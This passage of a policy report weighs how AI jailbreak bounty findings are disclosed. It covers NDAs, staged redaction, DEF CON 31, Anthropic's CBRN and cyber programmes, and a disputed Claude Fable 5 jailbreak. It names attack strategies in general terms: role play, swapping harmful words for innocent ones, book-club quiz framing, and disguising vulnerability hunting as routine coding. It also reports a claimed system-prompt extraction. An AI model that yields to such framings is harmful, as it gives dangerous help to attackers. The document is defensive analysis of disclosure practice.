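A closed programme wastes some of its participants' effort. Newcomers to a private bounty may spend weeks on approaches that others have already shown to fail, unless the organiser tells them, whereas anyone can read both the failed and successful attacks from LLMail-Inject. Researchers who build defences elsewhere learn nothing from the private bounty's participants. Some repetition helps the company measure how easily people find a jailbreak, but not every new participant has to start from nothing for that.

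Companies outside the programme may not hear about a flaw that affects them. Suppose a participant in OpenAI's bounty finds a prompt that also works on a Google model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether an NDA of this kind would let the participant warn Google. They add that the restrictions can keep governments from hearing about the problem. The participant could ask OpenAI for permission, but Google's users would remain exposed while OpenAI decided. This delay puts more people at risk when a jailbreak transfers well between models.

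Outsiders also can't check the company's judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic grade CBRN submissions against rubrics that participants haven't seen. If a company decides that a jailbreak isn't universal, the participant loses the prize and can't ask another expert to review the evidence in public. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, reports that companies listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to fix them. If testers with personal contacts at the companies have this little influence, an individual participant probably has even less.

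Other kinds of testing provide a partial check. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test about evading screening in which OpenAI had switched off its separate biological classifiers and an early variant of the model rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio published its summary about two weeks after the release.

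That summary explains what was wrong, how OpenAI responded and that the full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, but it doesn't include a working attack. This was an easier case than a bounty jailbreak, because the public never had access to the weak variant. Still, it shows that an outside tester can discuss a biological weakness publicly without waiting years. Bounty participants who have signed OpenAI's NDA can't do so unless the company agrees.

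The terms may also keep some of the best researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they might not be paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical. One user was interested in the work but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

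Independent researchers often depend on public findings for their reputation, so a small chance of $25,000 may be poor compensation for silence. But it's unclear from forum comments how many qualified people stayed away, and OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of applicants. Researchers who refuse the terms have few good alternatives. They can keep a CBRN jailbreak to themselves, try to reach someone at the company personally, or post it online, where criminals may see it before the developer does.

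Companies have also become less dependent on the researchers they lose by restricting publication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, and that OpenAI planned to continue after release. OpenAI doesn't have to negotiate publication rights with an automated attacker, but it owns the results, which makes it even harder for outsiders to check what the company knows about its own weaknesses.

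### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

A company can warn its competitors without telling the public. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such warnings. If OpenAI received a jailbreak that also worked on Gemini, it could pass the prompt to Google DeepMind through the Forum, and both could fix the problem before anyone published it. The participant's NDA need not prevent this, since OpenAI could send the warning itself.

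This could remove much of the harm to rivals that are members. It could also save some repeated work, because one developer could train its safeguards on attacks that another had paid for. Shared examples would be particularly valuable for CBRN jailbreaks, which companies can't safely collect from public datasets.

Companies don't necessarily share information just because an agreement permits it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge the members to use the channel extensively and to publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass the flaw reports they receive to competitors. They could easily have missed private exchanges, so developers may share more than the study found, but outsiders have no figures for estimating how much.

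The Forum also can't help everyone a closed bounty leaves out. Non-member developers get no warning through it, and neither do companies that have built products on their models. Independent researchers still can't study the attacks or check how the company graded them. Since the companies control the exchange, a participant whose jailbreak works on five models has no way to make sure all five developers hear about it.

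## Structured disclosure: review, redaction and delayed release

Structured disclosure requires several decisions about each submission, and most of them fall to the company whose product failed.

### Eight steps from report to release

Before a report can be reviewed, the company needs a channel that accepts it. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks and sends people who find them to a separate email address. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark a reply as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method behind it. They received no acknowledgement and could not track their report. A report sent this way can stall before anyone able to fix the flaw has read it.

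Staff then try to reproduce the flaw and decide whether the report contains enough detail to do so. In its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks this detail. It promises to acknowledge each submission within three working days but sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. AI flaws are often harder to reproduce than software bugs because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, and the company may have changed its safeguards since the participant wrote the report.

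The company then grades the severity, usually by itself, and acts sooner on more severe problems. Anthropic says that for the most severe class of jailbreak, it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the grade.

If the attack might work on other developers' systems, either the company or the finder has to warn them. The company may not want a rival to know about its weakness, and the finder may be afraid of breaking an agreement. The warning has to include the exact prompt, because a developer can't easily test for an attack using only a summary.

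Engineers then fix the flaw or decide that other work comes first. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, or Alt Security may have withheld unfixed flaws from the public, as careful researchers usually do.

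A company may also set reports aside while it works on a broader fix. In May 2026 Anthropic told bounty participants that it was working on a general fix for flaws that let Claude Code, its coding tool, run commands without the user's permission. It said it would probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates until the fix was ready.

After fixing a flaw, the company delays releasing the results while it checks that the fix works and other affected developers finish theirs. Unless the parties agreed on a deadline at the start, the release date depends on the slowest developer.

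Reviewers then decide what to remove. For a dangerous subject, they need a specialist and perhaps a lawyer. If the two disagree, the easiest solution is to cut the passage.

Finally, someone has to approve the release. In Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty, the finder has to wait for the company's written confirmation. By this stage the flaw no longer threatens the company's users, so nobody there has an urgent reason to approve the release. Without a publication deadline, a submission can stay at this step indefinitely.

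### What an organiser can release, and when

A submission has several layers, and each gives a malicious reader something different:

| Layer | What a malicious reader gains | When an organiser can usually release it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | A reason to look for it | At once if the flaw is harmless; otherwise after the fix, or as part of a total covering several months |
| Harm category, such as bias or cyberattacks | The subject to try | Together with the flaw's existence, in broad terms |
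| General method | A place to start looking | After the developer has blocked the technique and its obvious variations |
| Exact prompt | A working copy of the attack | After every affected developer has blocked it |
| Model's output | Whatever the model revealed | At once if harmless; never if it contains weapons information |

The last two layers differ most in how long they stay dangerous, since a recipe for a poison still works after the chatbot that supplied it has been trained to refuse.

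Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) describes a dataset that discloses more. It includes the prompts from successful attacks by human red-teamers, but none of the model's replies. With the help of legal counsel, the researchers also removed many tasks concerning biological, chemical and cyber security. Each record includes the red-teamer's main tactic and the time taken, so readers can still compare how much effort different tactics need.

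Removing the replies gives little protection by itself, because anyone can send a prompt that still works to the model and get a new reply. Removing the dangerous subjects helps more, but a reader may be able to replace the milder request in a prompt with a worse one. A release of this kind is therefore safest when the methods are already well known or developers have blocked them. Its benefit is that people who build defences get real attacks to train on, which a summary cannot provide.

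The most cautious way to release results is to publish only totals. Gray Swan (2025) published a snapshot of a contest on AI agents about a month after it ended. Participants had made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do 44 harmful things, and about 3.4% of the attempts, or 62,000, had succeeded. These totals are enough to show that determined people could break the agents many times. But a few very weak models could account for most of the successes, and readers couldn't tell from a single rate for all 22.

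An organiser can also delay a dataset until the attacks in it are much less effective, or give it to vetted researchers before everyone else. These researchers can study the complete prompts and check the organiser's grading. But their readers can't repeat the work and have to trust both the researchers and whoever selected them.

### One harmless submission under all three models

Suppose a public library runs a bounty on a chatbot that recommends novels and must never give away an ending. The library treats endings as seriously as a developer would treat weapons information. A participant finds that the chatbot reveals endings when a question looks like part of a book-club quiz. The trick also works on a bookshop's chatbot. The library receives the report on day 0 and fixes its chatbot on day 20. The bookshop needs 30 days to fix its own after it hears of the problem.

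| | Open | Structured | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and category: the chatbot can reveal endings | Public on day 0 | Public on day 40 | Confidential |
| General method: a quiz | Public on day 0 | Public on day 40 | Confidential |
| Exact prompt | Public on day 0 | Vetted researchers on day 40; public after six months | Confidential |
| Output: the ending | Public on day 0 | Removed permanently | Confidential |
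| What the bookshop hears | The same as everyone else, on day 0 | A private warning on day 3 | Nothing |
| How long readers can use the published prompt | 20 days on the library's chatbot, 30 on the bookshop's | No time, if both fixes hold | They never see it |
| What an outside researcher can do | Test other chatbots from day 0 | Test them from day 40, if vetted | Nothing with this submission |

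The outcomes in the structured column hold only if the library publishes on schedule. If it warns the bookshop but never publishes, the bookshop's customers are safe, but everyone else is no better off than under closed disclosure.

### DEF CON 31: a release in stages

An early attempt at staged release followed the public red-teaming event at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. The non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event with AI Village, a community of hackers who study AI. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, an account for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its kind.

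According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake or invent an ocean. Most of the material was far less dangerous than a CBRN jailbreak, though one challenge was to get instructions for secretly watching someone.

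The organisers planned to release the results over a year. Researchers would receive a scrubbed version of the data in September 2023 and could publish papers on it in February 2024. The organisers would publish their own transparency report that month and the full dataset in August 2024. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus before the full release.

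The first totals came out in the month of the event. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and judges accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%. Perhaps the judges had not yet graded every submission, since 2,702 is 45.39% of about 5,950. Readers can't check this from the totals alone, which is a small but typical weakness of releasing counts without the underlying records.

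OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the transparency report's summary. The most successful strategies, such as asking for a story or a role play, were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. Humane Intelligence put the dataset on GitHub, and the report described it as "semi-public".

The dataset did not identify which company's model produced each reply. This may have made it easier for eight rivals to take part, but it removed information that readers needed. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with additional safety layers, so readers can't tell whether an alarming reply came from an unfinished model or from something close to a commercial product. Employees of Cohere and Google helped write the report, and the participating companies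 reviewed it before publication, although its writers said they did the analysis independently.

The delay also made the data less useful for repairs, because developers had a year to replace the models before the planned date of the full release. Even the companies that got findings earlier had trouble with them. AI Village acknowledges on its page for *Generative Red Team 3*, the third event in the series, that findings from 2023 and 2024 came in formats that were hard for developers to use at scale. An organiser that wants its data to lead to fixes should therefore agree on the format with developers before the event.

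### Anthropic's February 2025 challenge: totals and broad strategies

Anthropic released much less from a public challenge that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic later tested in private bounties. At each of eight levels, participants had to get the model to answer a question on a CBRN topic. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

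HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak and another with a "borderline-universal" one, while the other two used several jailbreaks each.

HackerOne also listed four broad strategies that had worked particularly well, including role play and replacing harmful words with innocent ones. It left out the prompts, the model's answers and the number of people who passed each level. In terms of the layers above, the public learned that the flaws existed, what category they belonged to and, in very general terms, the method.

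The winning entries contained answers on CBRN topics, so Anthropic had good reason to withhold them. The strategies were already familiar, so naming them did little to help attackers or researchers. Readers learn that the filters could be made to fail with a lot of effort, which helps them judge a company's claims about its safeguards. But they can't judge how close "borderline-universal" was to universal, or use the entries to train a defence.

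Anthropic could also have reported how many attempts each team made at each level before its first success, without publishing any prompts. Those counts would have shown whether the filters protected some subjects better than others. A similar count was among the most informative results of LLMail-Inject.

### Anthropic's 2026 cyber programme: publication without an NDA

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic's HackerOne programme without signing an NDA, and may publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Finders can also report the jailbreak to other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, so a researcher has to choose between the freedom to publish under its programme and a chance of $50,000 under OpenAI's biology NDA.

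The programme followed a dispute over the Amazon jailbreak described earlier. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. To comply, Anthropic would have had to exclude foreign nationals, but it could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after training the new classifier, and announced the cyber programme at the same time. It also said a new team would monitor the main submission channels around the clock. It said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing.

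Katie Moussouris, who had seen the government's report on the jailbreak, described the general method in an article in The Atlantic on 16 June, two weeks before Anthropic announced the fix (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such a description would normally have helped attackers while the flaw was still open, but Fable 5 was suspended and nobody could use it. Taking a model offline can thus make early publication much safer for that model, but it does not protect other models with the same weakness, and few companies would take a model offline voluntarily.

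Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's open cyber programme and its confidential CBRN programme to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing fits their explanation, but the subjects also differ in a way that would justify different rules. Dangerous cyber output often loses its value once someone patches the affected software, while instructions for making a pathogen remain usable. Anthropic also regarded the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor, so it risked less by letting people publish them.

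The main uncertainty is what happens if Anthropic and the finder can't agree on a publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline after which the finder may publish without agreement. Without an NDA, the finder wouldn't breach one by publishing, but might lose other protection. In Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty, the promise not to take legal action covers only researchers who follow the disclosure policy. A fixed period, like CERT/CC's 45 days, would make clear when the finder may publish.

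### How long to wait when a flaw may have no fix

A fixed disclosure deadline like CERT/CC's suits flaws that the vendor can repair. How many AI flaws qualify depends partly on what counts as a repair.

Google expects such repairs to take long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested defences that learn from so few examples on six known jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy, they gave the defence one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 more attempts in the same style for other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on this material to screen prompts before they reached the model being protected.

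Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and that of unseen, altered versions by 93.6%. It hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. Much of this reduction in successful attacks came from the generated examples. With only the original examples, the filter let through an average of 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

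These results come from models that are now old, and from altered attacks that the researchers designed beforehand. A real attacker can keep changing a prompt until something works. If an altered attack used to succeed half the time, a 93.6% reduction would cut that to about 3%, so someone who tried 30 times could expect about one success. Peng and colleagues think rapid response is not enough on its own when a single answer could cause serious harm. They expect it to work better against misuse that needs a long series of exchanges, because the company then has time to notice and respond.

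Google and its critics are partly talking about different things. A filter blocks an attack before it reaches the model but leaves the model's weakness in place, and removing that weakness may well take years. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports both views. It trained a classifier against the reported technique in about two weeks, but says that making any model completely robust is probably impossible. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, a drawback that Peng and colleagues' test on everyday chatbot queries would not have revealed.

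An embargo only needs to last until the developer has blocked the submitted attack and its obvious variations, even if there is no full fix yet. By that standard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better argument for most jailbreaks, and an embargo of weeks or a few months seems reasonable.

Google's description fits some other flaws better. Filtering users' prompts won't stop a model from ranking job applicants unfairly, because the requests look normal. But a bias finding needs only a short embargo or none. The difficult cases are attacks that are both dangerous and hard to block. Some involve open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Others resemble ordinary requests, as the most successful strategies at DEF CON 31 did, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many innocent users.

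In these cases, the organiser can consider how soon attackers would find the flaw without help. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a criminal discovers it independently. The chance that none has done so is 73% after three months, 53% after six and 28% after a year. If the monthly chance of discovery is 30%, those odds fall to 34% after three months and about 1% after a year. These rates are invented, but the organiser can roughly estimate the real one from repeat submissions of the same attack. Secrecy keeps some value after one criminal finds the flaw, because the others don't all learn the method, but a long embargo achieves less when a flaw is easier to find.

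The layers allow a compromise. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, a researcher could describe a jailbreak in general terms after a set period, even if the developer had not fixed it, while keeping the full prompt confidential. The deadline would still put pressure on the developer, but missing it would not make a working attack public. If the general description would be enough to help attackers, the organiser could publish only the flaw's existence and category on that date, along with the developer's reason for needing more time.

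### The work of review and the risk of reconstruction

Someone has to read the material before its release, and large contests produce a lot of it. Reviewing the 300,000 chats from Anthropic's February challenge at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing the 17,469 conversations from DEF CON 31 at five minutes each would take about 1,460 hours.

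Running an event is labour-intensive even before redaction. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a two-day event at which 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports. The paper thanks one security company for staffing an operations centre throughout and another for having people constantly available to help. Anthropic (2025) kept its follow-up CBRN bounty invitation-only because of the work involved in responding to participants.

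A language model can do much of the sorting, but if its error rate in spotting hazardous material were about 1%, like that of the model that labelled LLMail-Inject's prompts, it would misjudge about 3,000 of 300,000 chats. A single missed answer about a pathogen could matter more than all the other errors combined.

Reviewing only the successful submissions takes much less time. The 2,702 that judges accepted at DEF CON 31 would take about 225 hours at the same five minutes each. But successes are the most dangerous part of the data, and readers can't work out how often attacks work without the failures. A random sample is a better compromise. Reviewers could read 1,000 conversations in about 83 hours, and the sample would represent the whole contest far more faithfully than examples the organiser had picked, provided the organiser published how many conversations it had removed from the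 sample and why.

Even a careful redaction can fail if readers can work out what is missing. Peng and colleagues used a language model to summarise the strategy behind one jailbreak and apply it to different harmful requests. An attacker could use this technique as easily as a defender, starting from a published jailbreak for a harmless subject. Replacing a dangerous request with a harmless one therefore hides the dangerous subject but still reveals the method.

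Readers can also combine sources. One company might publish the general method and withhold the prompt, while a researcher publishes a similar prompt without explaining why it works. Each release could be reasonable by itself. The fix can also provide clues, since anyone can send variations of the prompt to the updated model and see which it blocks. A reviewer who checks each submission on its own will miss both routes.

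An organiser could test the redaction before release by giving the edited version to several skilled red-teamers who had not seen the original, and asking them to recover the attack on a copy of the model from before the fix. A second group would try without the edited version. If the first group succeeded much sooner, the edited version would reveal too much. The test would take a few days of experts' time, so it makes sense only for the most dangerous submissions, and the organiser would have to repeat it when better models became available to help with the reconstruction.

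## Whether control over release lets companies withhold inconvenient findings

A company that reviews its own bounty results may remove a passage because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, and readers see the same gap either way. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities lists this among the drawbacks of structured disclosure, which gives AI companies "a more convenient excuse" not to release submissions. The point takes up one line of the report, but it depends on four premises:

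1. Some valid findings embarrass a company, whether or not they would help an attacker.
2. The company decides what to release.
3. Outsiders can't see what it removed.
4. Outsiders accept safety as a good reason for removing something.

If all four are true, a company can withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous, with little risk that anyone will prove otherwise. This excuse matters most under structured disclosure, because a company that publishes everything withholds nothing and one that runs a closed programme never promised to publish.

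The argument shows that companies could withhold inconvenient findings, but not that they do, because an honest company would also satisfy all four premises.

Withholding findings does more harm to the public if people would otherwise have posted them on social media. Levermore feared that bounties would draw in such findings, and suspected that some of the unreleased entries in the ChatGPT Feedback Contest were examples. Levermore also saw little reason for other companies to publish submissions, even those that were safe to release.

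The size of this loss depends on what participants would have done without the prize. Suppose a bounty brings in 100 findings, 30 of which participants would have posted anyway. If the company publishes 20, the public sees 10 fewer than it would have without the bounty. If it publishes 50, the public sees 20 more, because the prize money paid for searches that nobody would otherwise have made. Nobody knows what share of the findings from any real AI bounty would have been posted anyway.

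Participants in the biology bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic have run since 2023 sign NDAs. Levermore's expectation in 2023 that open contests would lead to more public disclosure than audits was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't apply to these bounties.

### Reputation, lawsuits and self-grading

Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood testing by outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this makes it damaging to admit that somebody has found a universal jailbreak, especially as the public becomes more worried about misuse. Disclosing a bounty's results can help a company's reputation if participants fail, but hurt it if they succeed.

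Companies may also fear that their records will be used against them in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a developer investigates a jailbreak report, grades it as severe and then takes three months to fix it, a plaintiff could use its records to show that it knew about the problem during that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that companies have a perverse incentive to leave such reports unacknowledged.

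SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models, has been cited as evidence that liability worries developers. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 but later backed away after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. The episode shows that at least one company cared about lawsuits, but not that it ever ignored a report because of them.

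Ignoring a report is also a poor legal strategy in some ways. The finder keeps a copy, and an automated reply may help prove that the company received it. If the flaw later causes harm, a jury may think worse of a company that did nothing than of one that acted slowly. Fear of lawsuits is probably a stronger reason not to publish a finding, or not to write down how serious it is, than not to read it.

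A company that grades flaws itself can act on these incentives without hiding anything outright. A low grade can help it avoid paying a prize, making an urgent repair and getting a bad headline. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies grade so differently that a flaw one developer puts in its top category might hardly interest another. They report that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, a grade that signifies "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

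In 2023 Gleave told Levermore that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties, since participants don't work for the company they are testing. Levermore expected some of that benefit to disappear if the judges came from inside the company. This is roughly what has happened in the private programmes, where people who aren't independent of the company decide whether the outside participants have found a flaw.

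### An unanswered report and six rewards

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a report of a chemical weapons jailbreak and received only an automated reply. Concern about liability could explain this, but so could an understaffed safety team or an inbox that nobody checks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge these other possibilities but suspect that the silence may reflect more than disorganisation. One case can't show which explanation is right, and Barton-Cooper doesn't know whether anyone at xAI read the report or whether the company fixed the flaw. The public knows that the report exists because Barton-Cooper had signed no NDA with xAI. If a company in a closed programme ignored a similar report, the finder might not be free to say so.

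Outsiders can sometimes count a company's rewards even when they can't read the findings. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used such a count to criticise OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The post said that the programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the lowest reward on offer.

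The July start date is doubtful, because OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026. A March start would mean the programme had rewarded at least two vulnerabilities a month, rather than about one every two months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's ordinary security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, which is about 12 a month. The safety programme still looks quiet by comparison, but much less so than the post suggests.

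The average payout is harder to explain. Quinn reported that the programme's page listed two rewards, averaging $500, within days of the launch. If OpenAI paid them after 25 March, the three-month average should have included them for most of June, which would have put it above the minimum. OpenAI may have been running the programme privately since July 2025 and paid both rewards well before the launch, which would also explain the start date. Alternatively, the start date may come from OpenAI's first biology bounty, which opened that July.

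The post's author thought OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust, but also considered that too few people knew about the bounty, or that OpenAI was interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Six rewards are compatible with any of these explanations. Whether that number is generous or needs explaining depends on how many reports researchers sent in. The author didn't accuse OpenAI of hiding findings, but complained that outsiders can't see which reports it accepted or rejected, or why.

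The count also excludes jailbreaks, the findings most likely to embarrass OpenAI, because they are outside the programme's scope. Even a complete list of the programme's rewards would contain no information about the biology bounties.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

The closely watched release of Claude Fable 5 tested how much outsiders could learn about a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June with a strong claim about its safeguards against hacking. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reported that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

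Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model narrows this claim. Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from about 100,000 attempts, or 36 seconds per attempt. Participants made those attempts on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful.

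Anthropic listed several reasons to be cautious about these results. Participants faced more restrictions than a real attacker would. They couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked it, and the private bounty was short and open only to people Anthropic had verified.

Soon after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, as well as what was supposedly the model's hidden system prompt.

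Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but the classifiers that block the most dangerous material run separately from the model and were still working. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information from public sources. Anthropic said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

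Anyone could compare Pliny's screenshots with public sources, but only Anthropic could check which model had written the answers or what else its logs contained. Pliny also counted any success in getting past the model's refusals as a "jailbreak", while Anthropic counted only methods that defeat its core safeguards and give real help with something dangerous. Anthropic's definition is sensible for judging risk, but outsiders will find it hard to contradict a company that chooses the definition and holds the logs, whether or not the company is right.

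Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by requesting a routine coding task instead of a security review. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on Thursday 11 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

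Amazon's motive for going to the government puzzled observers because it is a major investor in Anthropic. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security and that it doesn't share the details. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, wrote that it was also unclear when Amazon had first told Anthropic.

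**Export controls**

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat it would not describe.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm and contained no specific details of the concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Outsiders could at least time the shutdown. In a blog post about the announcement with the same title, Willison (2026) describes a script that queried the model about once a minute until it stopped answering at 9:59 pm.

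Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded the next day. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", since the administration wanted to lift the restriction once the company had patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously.

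Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and that recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. In both accounts, Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify withdrawing the model. The accounts differ on whether the government had explained its concern well enough for anyone to judge.

Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

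Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. Amazon's researchers had tested the models on code with known vulnerabilities and on new code with vulnerabilities they had planted, and turning the models' answers into test scripts took several manual steps. Moussouris concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders.

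Few people are better qualified than Moussouris to assess a vulnerability report, but Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, and nobody else could check her reading against the paper. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris acknowledged that these colleagues had not read the paper. They could judge from experience whether such models were useful to defenders, but they had to take the evidence on trust. Moussouris's review did little to reassure the government. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made matters worse.

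The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Moussouris had warned that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. The classifier does block more harmless coding requests.

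Anthropic's description of the finding had also changed. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, though all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic may not have had all the evidence on 12 June, but people who relied on its statements waited 18 days for the least flattering detail, and got it together with the reassuring comparison to other models.

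| Claim | Who made it | What outsiders could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-hour bounty found no universal jailbreak | Anthropic | The design of the bounty and its stated limits | The 100,000 attempts and how the organisers graded them |
| Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5 | Pliny | Whether the answers in the screenshots were already public | Which model wrote them |
| Weaker models could do what Amazon's report described | Anthropic | Whether those models find known vulnerabilities in public code | Whether they succeed on Amazon's own test cases |
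| The jailbreak threatened national security | The US government | Only officials' public statements | The evidence and reasoning behind the order |
| The new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Whether Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests | The tests behind the figure |

The episode is a poor example of a company withholding an inconvenient finding. Anthropic published more than Amazon or the government did, and the government based an unprecedented order on evidence it did not release. But if the technique was as harmless as Anthropic argued, publishing Amazon's paper would have done little damage and might have settled the dispute. Amazon wrote the paper, so Anthropic may not have been free to release it.

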